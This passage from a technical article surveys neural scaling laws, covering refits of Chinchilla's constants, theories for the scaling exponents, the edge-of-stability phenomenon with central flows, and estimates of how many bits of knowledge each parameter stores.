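| *β* | 0.28 | 0.366 (0.02) |
| Size term | 0.083 | 0.081 |
| Data term | 0.163 | 0.075 |
| Loss | 1.94 | 1.97 |

Hoffmann's group had averaged the fitting errors over the data points instead of summing them, so the fitting program stopped too early. Rounding *β* from 0.2849 to 0.28 in the paper added to the error. Besiroglu and colleagues calculated that a confidence interval as narrow as the published one, 0.454 to 0.455, would have required about 600,000 training runs.

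At the best split between size and data, *α* times the size term should equal *β* times the data term. For Chinchilla, the published constants give 0.028 and 0.046, which would mean the model was too big for its data. Under those constants, the best ratio was about 70 tokens per parameter, but Chinchilla was trained on 20. With the new constants, both products are about 0.028, and the direct fit agrees with the other two methods.

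This correction supports the form of the law but casts doubt on its constants. The data term for Chinchilla more than halved, yet the total predicted loss changed by less than 2% because the floor rose to compensate. The law can therefore fit the loss well even when its individual constants are uncertain, and *B* has a standard error of more than half its value.

The other methods have problems too. *Problems with Chinchilla Approach 2* (2026) identifies systematic biases in the second method, which fits a parabola to the losses at each compute budget and takes its lowest point as the best model size. A parabola is symmetric, but the loss curve given by the formula is asymmetric whenever *α* and *β* differ.

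### Where the formula breaks down

The formula can't hold for very small amounts of data. A model that guesses evenly among 32,000 possible tokens has a loss of 10.4. With the published constants, the formula predicts a higher loss than that for any network trained on fewer than about a million tokens. Hestness had already found the same limit in image classifiers, which did no better than guessing when trained on fewer than about 25 examples per class. Hoffmann's runs also provide no evidence about training repeatedly on the same text, because they made less than one full pass through the dataset.

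A less obvious failure comes from adding the size and data terms together. In a sum, doubling the parameters lowers the loss by the same amount however much data there is. Videau, Youbi-Idrissi and colleagues (2026), in *Skaling*, tested this on a grid of 404 training runs and found that size and data interact. Increasing both lowers the loss by more than the two separate gains added together. They proposed

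loss = *E* + (*A*/*N*^*α* + *B*/*D*^*β*)^*k*,

which is Hoffmann's formula when *k* = 1. Kaplan's formula for size and data together had a similar outer exponent, which Hoffmann's group dropped.

The extra exponent cut the average error in predicting larger networks on that grid from 1.48% to 0.47%. For runs well beyond the grid in both size and data, it cut the error from 5.17% to 0.70% in Videau's own set of runs, but only from 2.46% to 2.31% in the other. Hoffmann's version did worst where size and data were badly mismatched. Besiroglu's group had encountered the same problem and excluded five runs with fewer than 0.4 tokens per parameter from its main fit.

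In *On the origin of neural scaling laws*, Barkeshli, Alfarano and Gromov (2026) propose dropping the two-variable formula. They found that a small neural network interpolates between training runs more accurately than Hoffmann's formula does. But when they held either model size or data fixed and varied the other, a power law plus a constant floor fitted very well, with a squared error usually 5 to 100 times smaller than that of the best exponential curve. The single-variable power laws are therefore better supported than any formula for combining them.

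Barkeshli and colleagues also varied the data, replacing real text with output from simpler and simpler language models. The exponent for model size changed steadily as the text got simpler, while the exponent for data stayed near 0.5. Data quality also seems to affect the best split of compute between model size and data. Besiroglu and colleagues cite work on the DeepSeek models which found that the best number of tokens per parameter is lower when the data is better.

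### Whole training curves

These formulas mostly describe the loss at the end of training. In *Scaling Collapse Reveals Universal Dynamics in Compute-Optimally Trained Neural Networks*, Qiu, Xiao and colleagues (2025) compared the loss throughout training across models of different sizes. They trained Transformers with about 10 to 80 million parameters on artificial images and on records of chess games, each for about as long as makes the best use of computation at its size. They subtracted the estimated floor from the loss, divided the remainder by its final value, and plotted the result against the fraction of training completed. The curves for all sizes fell onto a single curve.

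Hoffmann's formula implies this if the learning rate is constant. At the best split, the data term at the end of training is *r* = *α*/*β* times the size term. After a fraction *x* of the run, the size term is the same and the data term is *x*^−*β* times its final value. So

excess loss at *x* / final excess loss = (*r* × *x*^−*β* + 1)/(*r* + 1),

and *N* has dropped out. With Besiroglu's exponents, a network of any size would be 14% above its final excess loss at the halfway point.

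In practice, developers usually lower the learning rate during training, and the curves then stop following power laws. The curves for different model sizes still collapsed, and more tightly than with a constant learning rate. For much of training, they differed less between sizes than between runs of the same size with different random seeds. Qiu and colleagues trace this to how noise in gradient descent depends on the learning rate.

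They also proved that curves can collapse in this way only if the best loss for each amount of computation, minus the floor, follows a power law. The collapse is therefore evidence for the form of the scaling law that doesn't depend on a handful of final losses, although the Transformers covered only an eightfold range of sizes. In simpler networks, using the same learning rate for every width was enough to break the collapse, even among small networks whose final losses were nearly identical.

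### Four of the five questions

The evidence so far is relevant to four of the five questions about a candidate law. The remaining question, whether anyone can derive the scaling law, is a separate subject.

Power laws with a floor hold over a wide range of systems, including networks that translate, recognise speech, play chess or generate driving video. They hold when there is enough data to do better than guessing, model size and data are not badly mismatched, and the training settings are good. Most studies have varied those settings very little. *Gemstones* (McLeish, Kirchenbauer and colleagues) released more than 4,000 saved models of up to 2 billion parameters, with many shapes and several training settings, and found that such choices affect the recommendations drawn from the fitted law. *(Mis)Fitting* (Li, Kudugunta and Zettlemoyer, 2025) adds that the choice of equation and the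 fitting method can also change a study's conclusions.

The law does hold under intervention, since researchers set *N* and *D* themselves and the loss changes as the law predicts. But the condition that settings be good could still make the law empty, if any deviation can be blamed on bad settings. When Hestness's larger language models deviated from the trend, the group treated this as a reason to tune them more. Porian's group avoided the problem by choosing the settings that gave the lowest loss on small networks, extending the trend in those settings to larger networks, and only then measuring the exponent. Qiu and colleagues suggest adjusting how training length grows with network size until the curves collapse. That may be a good way to train networks, but a collapse produced by such tuning is no longer evidence for the law.

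Only the power-law form of scaling laws is general. Their exponents change with the kind of data and even with how errors are counted, whereas springs that follow Hooke's law all share the exponent 1, though they differ in stiffness. The best split of compute between model size and training data has varied less than the constants used to calculate it. Hoffmann's group found that the best model size grows as compute to the power 0.50 on a second collection of web text and 0.53 on computer code.

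The law has also predicted new cases, including Chinchilla. Marin's advance forecast for a model with 25 billion parameters is a stricter test. But Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026) show in *Ambiguous Fits* that fits to the same data can give very different predictions. For four published sets of training runs, they looked for versions of Hoffmann's formula that fitted at least as well as the one found by the standard procedure, then extended them to 300 times the computation of the largest run. The resulting estimates of the computation needed to reach a given loss differed by a factor of 14 to 146, depending on the dataset. Poor fitting caused some of this difference, but on artificial data, the estimates from two fits within 1% of the best possible still differed by a factor of 75.

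Loss falls slowly as computation increases, so a forecast can be close to the actual loss and still be far off in terms of computation. With Besiroglu's constants, ten times Chinchilla's computation would lower its loss by only 2.7%, so a forecast that is 2.7% too high or too low is wrong by about a factor of ten in computation. Marin's error of 0.2% would correspond to about 15% of the computation at Chinchilla's scale, which is good by either measure.

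## Explaining the scaling exponents

Newton showed that Kepler's exponent of 1.5 follows from gravity. Scaling laws offer the clearest test of whether anyone can do the same for a regularity in AI, because researchers can check a theory's predicted exponents against the measured ones. A good derivation calculates the exponent's value from measurements that someone could make before training the network, with nothing left to adjust afterwards. Showing only that the loss should follow a power law isn't enough, since many mechanisms produce power laws.

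The value to be explained is uncertain. For language, published values of the data exponent (the power of the number of training tokens) include Kaplan's 0.095, Hoffmann's 0.28 and Besiroglu's 0.366. Kaplan's is probably too low because that fit had no term for irreducible loss. A theory that predicts 0.1 and one that predicts 0.35 can therefore both roughly agree with a published measurement.

### Dimension and skills

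One older idea starts from the data's dimension, the number of independent ways the data can vary. Suppose a network with *N* parameters splits a *d*-dimensional space of inputs into about *N* cells and fits a linear approximation in each. The width of a cell shrinks as *N*^(−1/*d*). The error of a linear approximation to a smooth curve is proportional to the square of the width, so a squared-error loss is proportional to the fourth power and falls as *N*^(−4/*d*). Kaplan's size exponent of 0.076 would then imply a dimension of about 53. This is hard to check against text because sequences of separate tokens have no obvious dimension of this kind, as Barkeshli and colleagues point out.

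Another idea is that networks learn the most commonly needed skills first. Dębowski (2025), in *From Zipf's Law to Neural Scaling through Heaps' Law and Hilberg's Hypothesis*, traces the mathematics to Marcus Hutter in 2021 and Eric Michaud and colleagues in 2023. Suppose text calls for the *k*-th most common skill with a frequency proportional to *k*^(−*a*). A network with room for *n* skills lacks all the rarer ones, whose combined frequency is proportional to *n*^(−(*a*−1)), so the size exponent is *a* − 1. The network has to see a skill some minimum number of times to learn it, so the number of skills it learns from *D* tokens grows as *D*^(1/*a*), and the data exponent is (*a* − 1)/*a*.

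Nobody has an agreed list of skills from which to measure *a*. But the two formulas together imply that

size exponent = data exponent / (1 − data exponent),

which needs no list. Hoffmann's published data exponent of 0.28 gives a size exponent of 0.39, not far from the published 0.34. Besiroglu's corrected value of 0.366 gives 0.58, and the corrected size exponent is only 0.348. So the theory did reasonably well until someone fixed the data.

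### Superposition and softmax

More recent proposals trace the exponents to the network. A network of width *m* represents each feature of its input, such as a word or a concept, as a direction in an *m*-dimensional space. At most *m* directions can be exactly perpendicular. Language has far more than *m* features, so their directions have to overlap, which researchers call superposition.

Yizhou Liu, Ziming Liu and Gore (2025) argued in *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* that these overlaps determine how the loss falls with width. If a network spreads many more than *m* directions as evenly as it can, two of them typically overlap by about 1/√*m*. The resulting error is proportional to the square of the overlap, so this part of the loss is proportional to 1/*m* and halves when the width doubles.

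They tested the argument on small networks that compress a long list of features into *m* numbers and then reconstruct it. They controlled how many features shared the space by changing a training setting that shrinks or grows the parameters. With little sharing, the networks represented only the most common features, and the loss followed a power law only if the feature frequencies did, which matched the skills account. With heavy sharing, the exponent was close to 1 whether the frequencies fell exponentially, in a straight line or as a power law. It rose above 1 only when the frequencies were very uneven. For four families of real language models, with about 100 million to 70 billion parameters, the measured exponent was 0.91 ± 0.04.

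A separate argument explains how loss falls with training time. The last step of a language model, the softmax, turns a list of scores into probabilities by exponentiating and rescaling them. Usually only a few next tokens are plausible, so the network needs large scores to concentrate probability on them. *Universal One-third Time Scaling in Learning Peaked Distributions* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) analyses a one-layer network whose scores have typical size *s*. When *s* is fairly large but still well below the value that would match the data, the excess loss is proportional to 1/*s*. Its slope is then proportional to 1/*s*², so gradient descent increases *s* at a rate proportional to 1/*s*². As a result, *s*³ grows in proportion to training time, and the excess loss falls as time^(−1/3). In a single pass through the data, training time is roughly proportional to the number of tokens,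 so the data exponent should also be about one third.

*Neural Scaling Universality* (Liu and Gore, 2026) combines these two results with a third, that part of the loss is proportional to 1/depth because similar layers average out each other's errors. The number of parameters, *N*, grows as width² × depth. If width and depth grow in proportion, each is proportional to *N*^(1/3), so the size exponent is one third, close to the corrected 0.348.

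These predictions are bold because they need no measurements of the text. The depth prediction is weaker than the others because the theory allowed an exponent of either 1 or 3, depending on how the layers work together, and the choice between them relied on evidence from trained models. In *Neural Scaling Laws Trilogy*, Yizhou Liu fitted all three exponents to the roughly 200 Hoffmann data points with the lowest losses. The fit gave 0.98 ± 0.08 for width, 1.2 ± 0.3 for depth and 0.30 ± 0.01 for data. The data exponent is near one third but more than three standard errors away from it, which Liu attributes to tokens being only approximately proportional to training time.

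### From correlations between words to the exponent

*Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language* (Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues, 2026) calculates the data exponent from two properties of the text. The theory covers networks that are large enough, and trained for long enough, that only the amount of data limits their performance.

The first property is how quickly the correlation between two tokens fades with the distance between them. In a story about a girl called Lily, "she" is more likely than usual a few words after "Lily", and slightly more likely fifty words after. For every pair of token types, Cagnetta and colleagues took the probability of seeing one *n* places after the other, and subtracted what it would be if the two were independent. They summarised the resulting table by its largest singular value, a measure of its strongest pattern. This strength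 falls roughly as *n*^(−*β*). (This *β* has nothing to do with the one in Hoffmann's formula.)

A network sees only a sample of the text. In a sample of *D* tokens, chance alone produces apparent correlations of about 1/√*D*, and a real correlation is detectable only if it is stronger than that. Tokens at distance *n* therefore become useful once *n*^(−*β*) exceeds 1/√*D*, up to a constant, which requires *D* to be about *n*^(2*β*). Turning this around, the longest context a network can use grows with the data as

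*n*\* ∝ *D*^(1/(2*β*)).

The second property is how much context helps. Given the previous *n* tokens, some uncertainty about the next one remains, and the theory assumes that this uncertainty falls towards its floor as *n*^(−*γ*). If the network makes nearly the best possible use of the context within its reach, its excess loss is proportional to (*n*\*)^(−*γ*). Substituting for *n*\* gives

data exponent = *γ*/(2*β*).

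For TinyStories, a collection of short stories that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 wrote, *γ* is 0.325 and *β* is 0.88. Using tokens twice as far back takes 2^1.76, or 3.4, times as much data. With ten times as much data, the usable context becomes 3.7 times as long, and the excess loss falls to 3.7^(−0.325), or 65%, of what it was. The scaling exponent for data is therefore 0.325/1.76 = 0.185.

Cagnetta's group compared such predictions with the slopes of real learning curves on TinyStories and WikiText, a collection of Wikipedia articles. The measured ranges are 95% confidence intervals.

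| | TinyStories | WikiText |
|---|---|---|
| *γ* | 0.325 ± 0.003 | 0.265 ± 0.016 |
| *β* | 0.88 ± 0.06 | 0.94 ± 0.16 |
| Predicted exponent | 0.185 ± 0.013 | 0.141 ± 0.025 |
| Measured, first 5 points | 0.177 to 0.195 | 0.132 to 0.155 |
| Measured, first 12 points (TinyStories) or 8 (WikiText) | 0.149 to 0.175 | 0.147 to 0.161 |

This is good agreement for a formula with no adjustable parameters. The theory also predicts the shape of the curves. For each context length *n*, Cagnetta and colleagues plotted the loss multiplied by *n*^*γ* against the amount of data divided by *n*^(2*β*), and the curves for different lengths fell close to a single curve. The exception was a LLaMA-style model on TinyStories, whose curves lined up best with *β* at about 0.65, well below the measured value, although the overall slope was still compatible with the prediction. The researchers do not explain this discrepancy.

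The theory also assumes that networks quickly learn to use the context within their reach. On TinyStories, the remaining error at every context length up to 12 tokens fell faster with data than the predicted overall rate, as this assumption requires.

### How far the agreement goes

The tests were small, with a main model of about 98 million parameters and a usable context of at most a few tens of tokens. Leading developers train on trillions of tokens with contexts of 100,000 or more. On TinyStories, the measured slope drifts downwards as the fit includes larger datasets. Cagnetta and colleagues expect this kind of drift once the usable context approaches the network's maximum. On WikiText, the correlations follow one power law up to about 32 tokens and a different one beyond, so the theory implies that the exponent should change when the usable context passes that point.

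The measurement of *γ* also depends somewhat on networks. Counting how often every possible context occurs is infeasible, so the group trained networks and used their losses to estimate the uncertainty in the text. Networks with different designs gave compatible values, which suggests that the estimates reflect the text. For WikiText, however, the central estimate rests on contexts of one, two and three tokens. A power law may also be only an approximation. *Scaling limit of the Random Language Model* (2026) measured the same kind of curve and found that, for Qwen and Llama models, the uncertainty at first seems to fall faster than a power law.

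These exponents are hard to compare with others because Cagnetta and colleagues fitted straight lines to the loss on logarithmic axes without first subtracting a floor. Barkeshli's group found that leaving out the floor can more than halve an exponent. The predicted 0.14 to 0.19 may therefore be right for fits without a floor and not conflict with Hoffmann's 0.28 or Besiroglu's 0.366, which come from fits with one. But developers use exponents from fits with a floor, and the theory has yet to predict one of those.

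### Power laws without power laws in the data

Barkeshli and colleagues asked whether the data needs to contain any power laws. They built a random network of 8,192 points with about 53,000 links, giving each point about 13 neighbours. A walker moved from each point to a neighbour chosen at random, and small Transformers learned to predict the next point. This data contains no power law. The points are about equally common, and correlations along the walk decay exponentially.

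The loss still followed power laws, with an average exponent of 0.75 for data and 1.03 for model size. When fitted to loss against data, a power law with a floor had a squared error about 24 times smaller than the best exponential curve. Counting how often each step occurs would give a data exponent of 1, so the Transformers learned more slowly from data than this counting method would.

This refutes the claim that power laws in the loss require power laws in the data, but it doesn't refute Cagnetta's theory, which gives one way for a power law to arise. On a random walk, the next step depends only on the current point, so longer contexts don't improve the prediction, and all the error comes from learning the table of steps imperfectly. Cagnetta's full formula allows for this case. In it, the exponent is the smaller of *γ*/(2*β*) and a second number, *δ*, which describes how fast the network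 learns to use context already within its reach.

Barkeshli's artificial texts are a harder test for all of these explanations. In the simplest, each token depended only on the one before. Two-layer Transformers trained on it had a data exponent of 0.55, against 0.41 for real text in the same set-up. Cagnetta's theory suggests a difference in this direction, since real text adds a second bottleneck, but the difference is modest given that the simple text has no long-range structure. The size exponent fell from 0.98 to 0.50, which fits poorly with Liu and Gore's expectation that the text affects the coefficients but not the exponents.

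### Zipf's law and a limit on learning

Linguists knew about power laws in text long before anyone trained a language model. According to Zipf's law, the *k*-th most common word in a text has a frequency roughly proportional to 1/*k*. Dębowski proves a chain of theorems, each with its own assumptions, that leads from Zipf's law to neural scaling:

1. If word frequencies fall as *k*^(−*a*), with *a* greater than 1, the number of different words in a text of *t* words grows roughly as *t*^(1/*a*). This is Heaps' law.
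2. If each new item brings some information that the earlier ones didn't contain, the total information in the text has a part that grows at least that fast, on top of a part proportional to *t*. Hilberg's hypothesis is that this extra part grows as a power, *t*^*b*.
3. If it does, the excess loss of a model trained on *t* tokens can't fall faster than about *t*^(−(1−*b*)), whatever the model's design.

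For the second step, Dębowski uses an artificial source in which every token names a fact and gives its value, such as "fact 12 is true". Only the first mention of a fact is informative, so learning slows as new facts become rarer. Real language is less tidy, and Dębowski presents the source as an abstraction.

The chain gives only an upper limit on the data exponent. Starting it from the measured Zipf exponent doesn't work well, because *a* is close to 1, which would make the Heaps exponent close to 1 as well, but novels give about 0.8. Starting from *b* works better. Estimates from compression programs put *b* at about 0.8, which would cap the data exponent at 0.2, below both Hoffmann's value and Besiroglu's. *Self-similar Organization of Information in Language* (2026) used language models to measure the information that adjacent stretches of text share, which should grow with the same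 exponent, and found 0.56 to 0.66 for books and scientific papers. That raises the cap to between 0.34 and 0.44, which removes the conflict. The comparison is rough, because the theorem concerns the hardest stretch of later text, while the measured exponents come from ordinary test text.

Dębowski's limit and Cagnetta's formula are compatible. If uncertainty falls as *n*^(−*γ*), then *b* is 1 − *γ*, and the limit on the data exponent is *γ* itself. For TinyStories that limit is 0.325, while Cagnetta's formula gives 0.185. The formula's value is lower because faint correlations are hard to detect in a finite sample, and the gap would vanish if *β* were 0.5. The estimates of *b* also vary too much for a precise prediction. They imply values of *γ* from 0.2 to 0.44, and with *β* at 0.9, Cagnetta's formula then gives anything from 0.11 to 0.24.

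### A law about networks or about language?

If *γ*/(2*β*) is the right formula, someone could calculate the data exponent without knowing anything about the network. The scaling law would then be a fact about language that training networks reveals. Cagnetta's experiments support this. Changing the text from TinyStories to WikiText changed the measured exponent, but when the Transformer's design changed, the exponent was still compatible with the same prediction.

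Such a law could still be quite general. *A scaling law of contextual persistence in human language* (2026) measured how the influence of context fades with distance in ten collections of text, in languages including English, German, Russian, Turkish and Finnish. The exponents clustered around 1. Cagnetta's group measured a different correlation, but this result suggests that languages may be alike in such respects, and so may have similar scaling exponents.

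Liu and Gore instead attribute the exponents to the softmax, the crowding of features and the averaging across layers, and think the text affects only the coefficients. Cagnetta and colleagues suggest that the text sets the exponents, which a broad class of deep networks shares, while the coefficients differ between networks. The two groups disagree about what sets the exponents, but agree that the exponents are more general than the coefficients.

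I find the most convincing answer is that the law belongs to the pairing of a learner with a kind of text.

Cagnetta's own formula supports this, since *γ*/(2*β*) describes the text, *δ* depends on the network, and the smaller of the two determines the rate of improvement. Shallow networks would probably fail the requirement of fast learning, and on some artificial languages convolutional networks, an older design, learn from less data than Transformers do. Researchers therefore need a theory of language to work out the rate that the text allows, and a theory of learning to work out which networks reach it. Dębowski likewise wants researchers to study the statistical laws of language and the scaling laws of learning together.

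Liu and Gore suggest that both accounts of the exponent could be true at different times. Early in training, a network's predictions are still flat, the softmax matters little, and the exponent depends on the data. Later the predictions sharpen and the exponent settles at one third. Researchers could test this by training one network design for a long time on two texts with clearly different values of *γ*/(2*β*), and fitting both curves with a floor. If Liu and Gore are right, the two exponents should differ at first and then both approach one third. If the exponent depends on the data throughout training, they should remain different.

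## Regularities found by measurement and rules derived from mathematics

Scaling laws began as measurements, and theorists still disagree about how to derive them. Researchers also measured the edge of stability, another regularity in neural networks, and then explained most of it. They have measured how many facts a network can store but have not derived the number. They derived a rule for setting the learning rate before anyone tested it on large models, and they proved that idealised training leaves certain combinations of parameters unchanged.

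### The edge of stability

Curvature is the rate at which a slope changes. The one-parameter model described earlier had a slope of 8*w* − 24, so its curvature is 8 everywhere. A real network's loss curves by different amounts in different directions, and its sharpness is the curvature in the direction where it curves most. (In mathematical terms, this is the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives.)

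Sharpness limits the learning rate. Consider the loss ½*Sx*², which has curvature *S* and its minimum at *x* = 0. The slope is *Sx*, so a step of gradient descent with learning rate *η* gives

new *x* = *x* − *ηSx* = (1 − *ηS*)*x*.

If *η* is 0.1, a curvature of 19 multiplies *x* by −0.9 at each step, and a curvature of 21 multiplies it by −1.1.

| Step | *x* when *S* = 19 | *x* when *S* = 21 |
|---|---|---|
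| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | −0.9 | −1.1 |
| 2 | 0.81 | 1.21 |
| 3 | −0.729 | −1.331 |
| 50 | 0.005 | 117 |

In both cases *x* jumps across the minimum at every step, but the jumps shrink when *S* = 19 and grow when *S* = 21. The borderline is a multiplier of −1, which occurs at *S* = 2/*η* = 20. The one-parameter model also failed at a learning rate of 0.3 because its curvature of 8 is above the threshold for that rate, 6.7.

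Classical theory suggested that training works only if the sharpness stays below 2/*η*, where *η* is the learning rate. Cohen, Kaur and colleagues (2021) tested this in *Gradient Descent on Neural Networks Typically Occurs at the Edge of Stability*, using full-batch gradient descent, in which every step uses the whole training set. The sharpness rose to 2/*η*, then stayed there or just above. The loss went up and down from step to step but fell in the long run. In a small image classifier with a learning rate of 0.01, the sharpness levelled off at about 200.

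The same thing happened in eleven variants of small image classifiers, a Transformer trained on Wikipedia text, and three standard image networks. Avoiding the edge would have made training much slower. When one of the standard networks was trained with tiny steps, its sharpness rose from 6.3 to 2,227.6. Keeping the sharpness below the threshold throughout would have required a learning rate under 0.0009 and at least 16,622 steps, whereas training at a learning rate of 0.16 took 329 steps.

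The regularity also held when Cohen's group changed the training settings. When they cut the learning rate from 2/200 to 2/300 partway through a run, the sharpness immediately began to rise again and levelled off at the new threshold. Momentum, a variant of gradient descent that carries over a fraction *β* of the previous step, has a threshold of (2 + 2*β*)/*η* on a quadratic loss. With *β* = 0.9 and a learning rate of 0.01, the threshold is 380, compared with 200 without momentum. The sharpness rose to the calculated threshold at every momentum setting the group showed.

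The discovery drew on theory. The number 2/*η* came from the quadratic calculation, and Stanisław Jastrzębski and colleagues had conjectured much of the pattern in 2020. But the calculation also wrongly implies that training should diverge soon after the sharpness crosses the threshold.

### Why training doesn't blow up

Damian, Nichani and Lee (2022), in *Self-Stabilization*, found the missing part of the explanation by keeping one more term in the approximation of the loss. The loss can be pictured as a valley whose walls vary in steepness along its length. If *x* is the distance from the valley floor and *S* is the curvature of the walls, the loss includes ½*Sx*². Whenever *x* is not zero, moving to a place with a smaller *S* lowers the loss, so gradient descent gets a push towards flatter regions, with a strength proportional to *x*². Because *x* is squared, swings to either side of the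 valley floor push in the same direction.

With a learning rate of 0.1, the cycle goes like this:

1. Ordinary training carries the network into sharper regions, until the sharpness passes 20.
2. At a sharpness of 21, the swings across the valley grow by 10% per step.
3. The swings become so large that their push towards flatter regions outweighs the ordinary sharpening.
4. The sharpness drops to 19, say, where the swings shrink by 10% per step, and the cycle starts again.

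If *y* is the amount by which the sharpness exceeds 2/*η*, the approximate equations are

new *x* = −(1 + *ηy*)*x*

new *y* = *y* + *η*(*α* − ½*βx*²).

Here *α* measures how strongly ordinary training raises the sharpness, and *β* (no longer the momentum) is the squared length of the gradient of the sharpness. The two effects on sharpness balance when *x*² = 2*α*/*β*. After a change of variables, the equations become the ones biologists use to model populations of predators and prey.

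Damian and colleagues analysed the case in which only one direction has reached the threshold. Usually several reach it, and their swings interact chaotically. Cohen, Damian and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Optimization in Deep Learning with Central Flows*, which appeared at a conference in 2025, stopped trying to follow the swings and averaged over them. The average of *x* is zero because left and right cancel, but the average of *x*², written *σ*², is not. The averaged path, which they call the central flow, obeys

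rate of change of *θ* = −*η*(∇*L* + ½*σ*²∇*S*).

When ordinary training would raise the sharpness, only one value of *σ*² holds it at 2/*η*. For a single direction, that value is 2*α*/*β*, the balance point from before, so it does not need to be fitted.

The central flow stayed close to the actual path of the parameters in several network designs. In one image-classifying Transformer with three directions at the threshold, it also predicted the average size of the swings along each direction. It becomes less accurate as the learning rate grows. Sudden spikes in the loss can also make it less accurate, and these spikes seem more common with the kind of loss function that language models use.

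The derivation was informal, and theorists have since worked to make it more rigorous. Berthier (2026), in *The Multiple Timescales of Gradient Descent on the Edge of Stability*, derived the central flow for valleys whose walls are very steep compared with the slope of the floor. If *ε* is the small ratio of the floor's slope to the walls' steepness, the swings take about one step, the cycles of sharpness about 1/√*ε* steps, and movement along the valley about 1/*ε* steps. For *ε* = 0.0001 that is 1, 100 and 10,000 steps, far enough apart to average over the faster motions. Berthier's derivation is still not a rigorous proof, and the central flow fails in some artificial examples.

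The central flow also simplifies what happens at the threshold by holding the sharpness at exactly 2/*η*. *Edge Flow* (2026) reports that the sharpness settles somewhat above 2/*η* once several directions are involved. *Unifying Central Flow, Rod Flow, and the Edge Coupling* (2026) shows that averaging a more detailed model, rod flow, over the cycles of sharpness gives the central flow, so the rival models seem to differ mainly in how much detail they keep.

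Nobody has explained in general why the sharpness rises. According to *SGD at the Edge of Stability* (2026), there is a proof for two-layer linear networks, which leave out the nonlinear operation. *Understanding Sharpness Dynamics in NN Training with a Minimalist Example* (2025) finds that the rise is larger with more data, more layers or larger batches. If the rise is too small for the sharpness to reach 2/*η*, training does not reach the edge of stability.

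### The edge in language models

Developers almost never use full-batch gradient descent. With small random batches, the sharpness often doesn't settle at any fixed value, as Cohen and colleagues reported in 2021. Cai, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Does LLM Pre-Training Typically Occur at the Edge of Stability?*, therefore used a broader definition. At a given point in training, they replaced the loss with a quadratic approximation, corrected for directions in which the loss curves downwards, and tried different learning rates. Under their definition, training is at the edge of stability if a somewhat higher rate makes the approximation diverge but hardly affects real training. In one run, the approximation was stable at the actual learning rate and diverged at 1.2 times that rate.

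Cai's group found the edge in most of the training of language models with up to 787 million parameters. It disappeared when the batches were too small or when the learning rate became very small, as often happens late in training.

Meterez, Nair and colleagues (2026), in *A Defense of the Quadratic Model*, varied both the batch size and the learning rate for a model with 150 million parameters. They found the original edge with large batches, but with small and medium ones they found a different edge, where the noise from random batches sets the limit. They conclude that most language-model training happens at one of these two edges, and point out that Cai's test can't distinguish them because it changes only the learning rate. The general regularity seems to be that training drifts to the limit of stability, which is 2/*η* when there is no noise.

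### Two bits per parameter

Allen-Zhu's *Physics of Language Models* is the most explicit attempt to find laws of AI by experiment alone. Allen-Zhu divides intelligence into parts such as language structure, knowledge and reasoning, and trains models on artificial data that isolates one part at a time. The programme's best-known number comes from a 2024 study of knowledge, in which Allen-Zhu and Yuanzhi Li trained models on short biographies of invented people and worked out how many bits of factual information each model had stored.

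The facts in the biographies were drawn at random, so the amount of information they contain is known exactly. Each person had one of 2 pronouns, 67,200 birth dates, 200 birth cities, 300 universities, 100 fields of study and 263 employers. That makes about 2 × 10¹⁴ combinations, or 47.6 bits per person. The names came from a pool of 160 million, which adds about log₂(160/10) = 4 bits per person when there are 10 million people. The whole set holds about 516 million bits.

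The researchers measured what a model had learned by its loss on the names and facts, ignoring filler such as "was born on". A model that guesses at random among 263 employers has about 8 bits left to learn. One that gives the right employer a probability of one half lacks 1 bit, so it has learned about 7. The researchers also proved that, when the facts are randomly generated, a model's parameters must hold at least about as many bits as the model has learned by this measure.

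The first models followed the GPT-2 design, had between 1 million and 500 million parameters, and were trained on every fact 1,000 times. At their best, they stored slightly more than 2 bits per parameter, and none exceeded 2.3. Depth and width made little difference. Models that needed to store no more than 1.8 bits per parameter learned nearly everything, so about 290 million parameters are enough for the 10 million biographies.

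The figure also stayed close to 2 when Allen-Zhu and Li had another language model rewrite the biographies, changed the length and variety of the facts, or switched to the newer LLaMA and Mistral designs. It stayed there even when they removed the MLP layers, the part of a Transformer where researchers usually expect facts to be stored. Rounding every parameter to 8 bits did not lower the figure, but other changes did.

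| Change | Effect on capacity |
|---|---|
| Model sees each fact 100 times, not 1,000 | Falls to about 1 bit per parameter |
| Same, with the LLaMA or Mistral design | About 1.3 times lower again |
| Rounding parameters to 4 bits | Falls to about 0.7 bits |
| Splitting the network into 32 "experts", with few active at a time | About 1.3 times lower |
| Adding seven junk tokens per useful one, with 100 views of each fact | 20 times lower than without junk |
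| Same, with a special token before useful text | Only 2 times lower |

Allen-Zhu and Li call the result a "precise, universal scaling law" for sufficiently trained Transformers. That condition excludes much of the web text used to train models, where many facts are rare and most of the surrounding text is useless. They also estimate that a model with 7 billion parameters could store 14 billion bits, more than English Wikipedia and textbooks contain, but this estimate is an extrapolation to 14 times the size of their largest models.

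Even with thorough training, the constant depends on what the model has to store. Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, trained GPT-style models on strings of random tokens, so the models had nothing to learn except the strings. Each string had 64 tokens from a vocabulary of 2,048, so it contained 64 × 11 = 704 bits. As the datasets grew, the amount each model memorised levelled off at around 3.5 bits per parameter, with individual designs ranging from 2.9 to 3.9. Doubling the precision of the parameters from 16 to 32 bits raised the average only from 3.51 to 3.83.

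This conflicts with the claim that models can store only 2 bits per parameter, at least if that claim is about information in general. One possible reason for the gap is that models trained on biographies also have to learn English sentences, which doesn't count towards their score. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) treats the two results as a range of 2 to 4 bits.

The proportionality between capacity and model size seems more reliable than the constant. Morris's group used it in a formula for how reliably an attacker can tell whether a given text was in the training data. This gets harder as the dataset grows relative to the model's capacity. They chose three dataset sizes for which the formula predicted scores of 0.55, 0.75 and 0.95 on a 1.5-billion-parameter model, where 0.5 is what guessing would score. The measured scores were 0.55, 0.71 and 0.96.

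Nobody has derived either constant for a Transformer. Thomas Cover proved in 1965 that a perceptron (a single-layer network) with *n* parameters can learn arbitrary yes-or-no labels for about 2*n* inputs, which is 2 bits per parameter. This matches Allen-Zhu and Li's figure, but probably by coincidence, since the figure for Transformers is about 3.5 when they learn random strings.

Another open question is whether results from artificial data carry over to real text. In the 2025 instalment, Allen-Zhu used artificial tasks to develop Canon layers, a small addition that mixes information between neighbouring tokens, then confirmed that they helped in ordinary training runs. This is encouraging for the method, but it supports a design choice rather than the 2-bit figure.

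### Networks of infinite width

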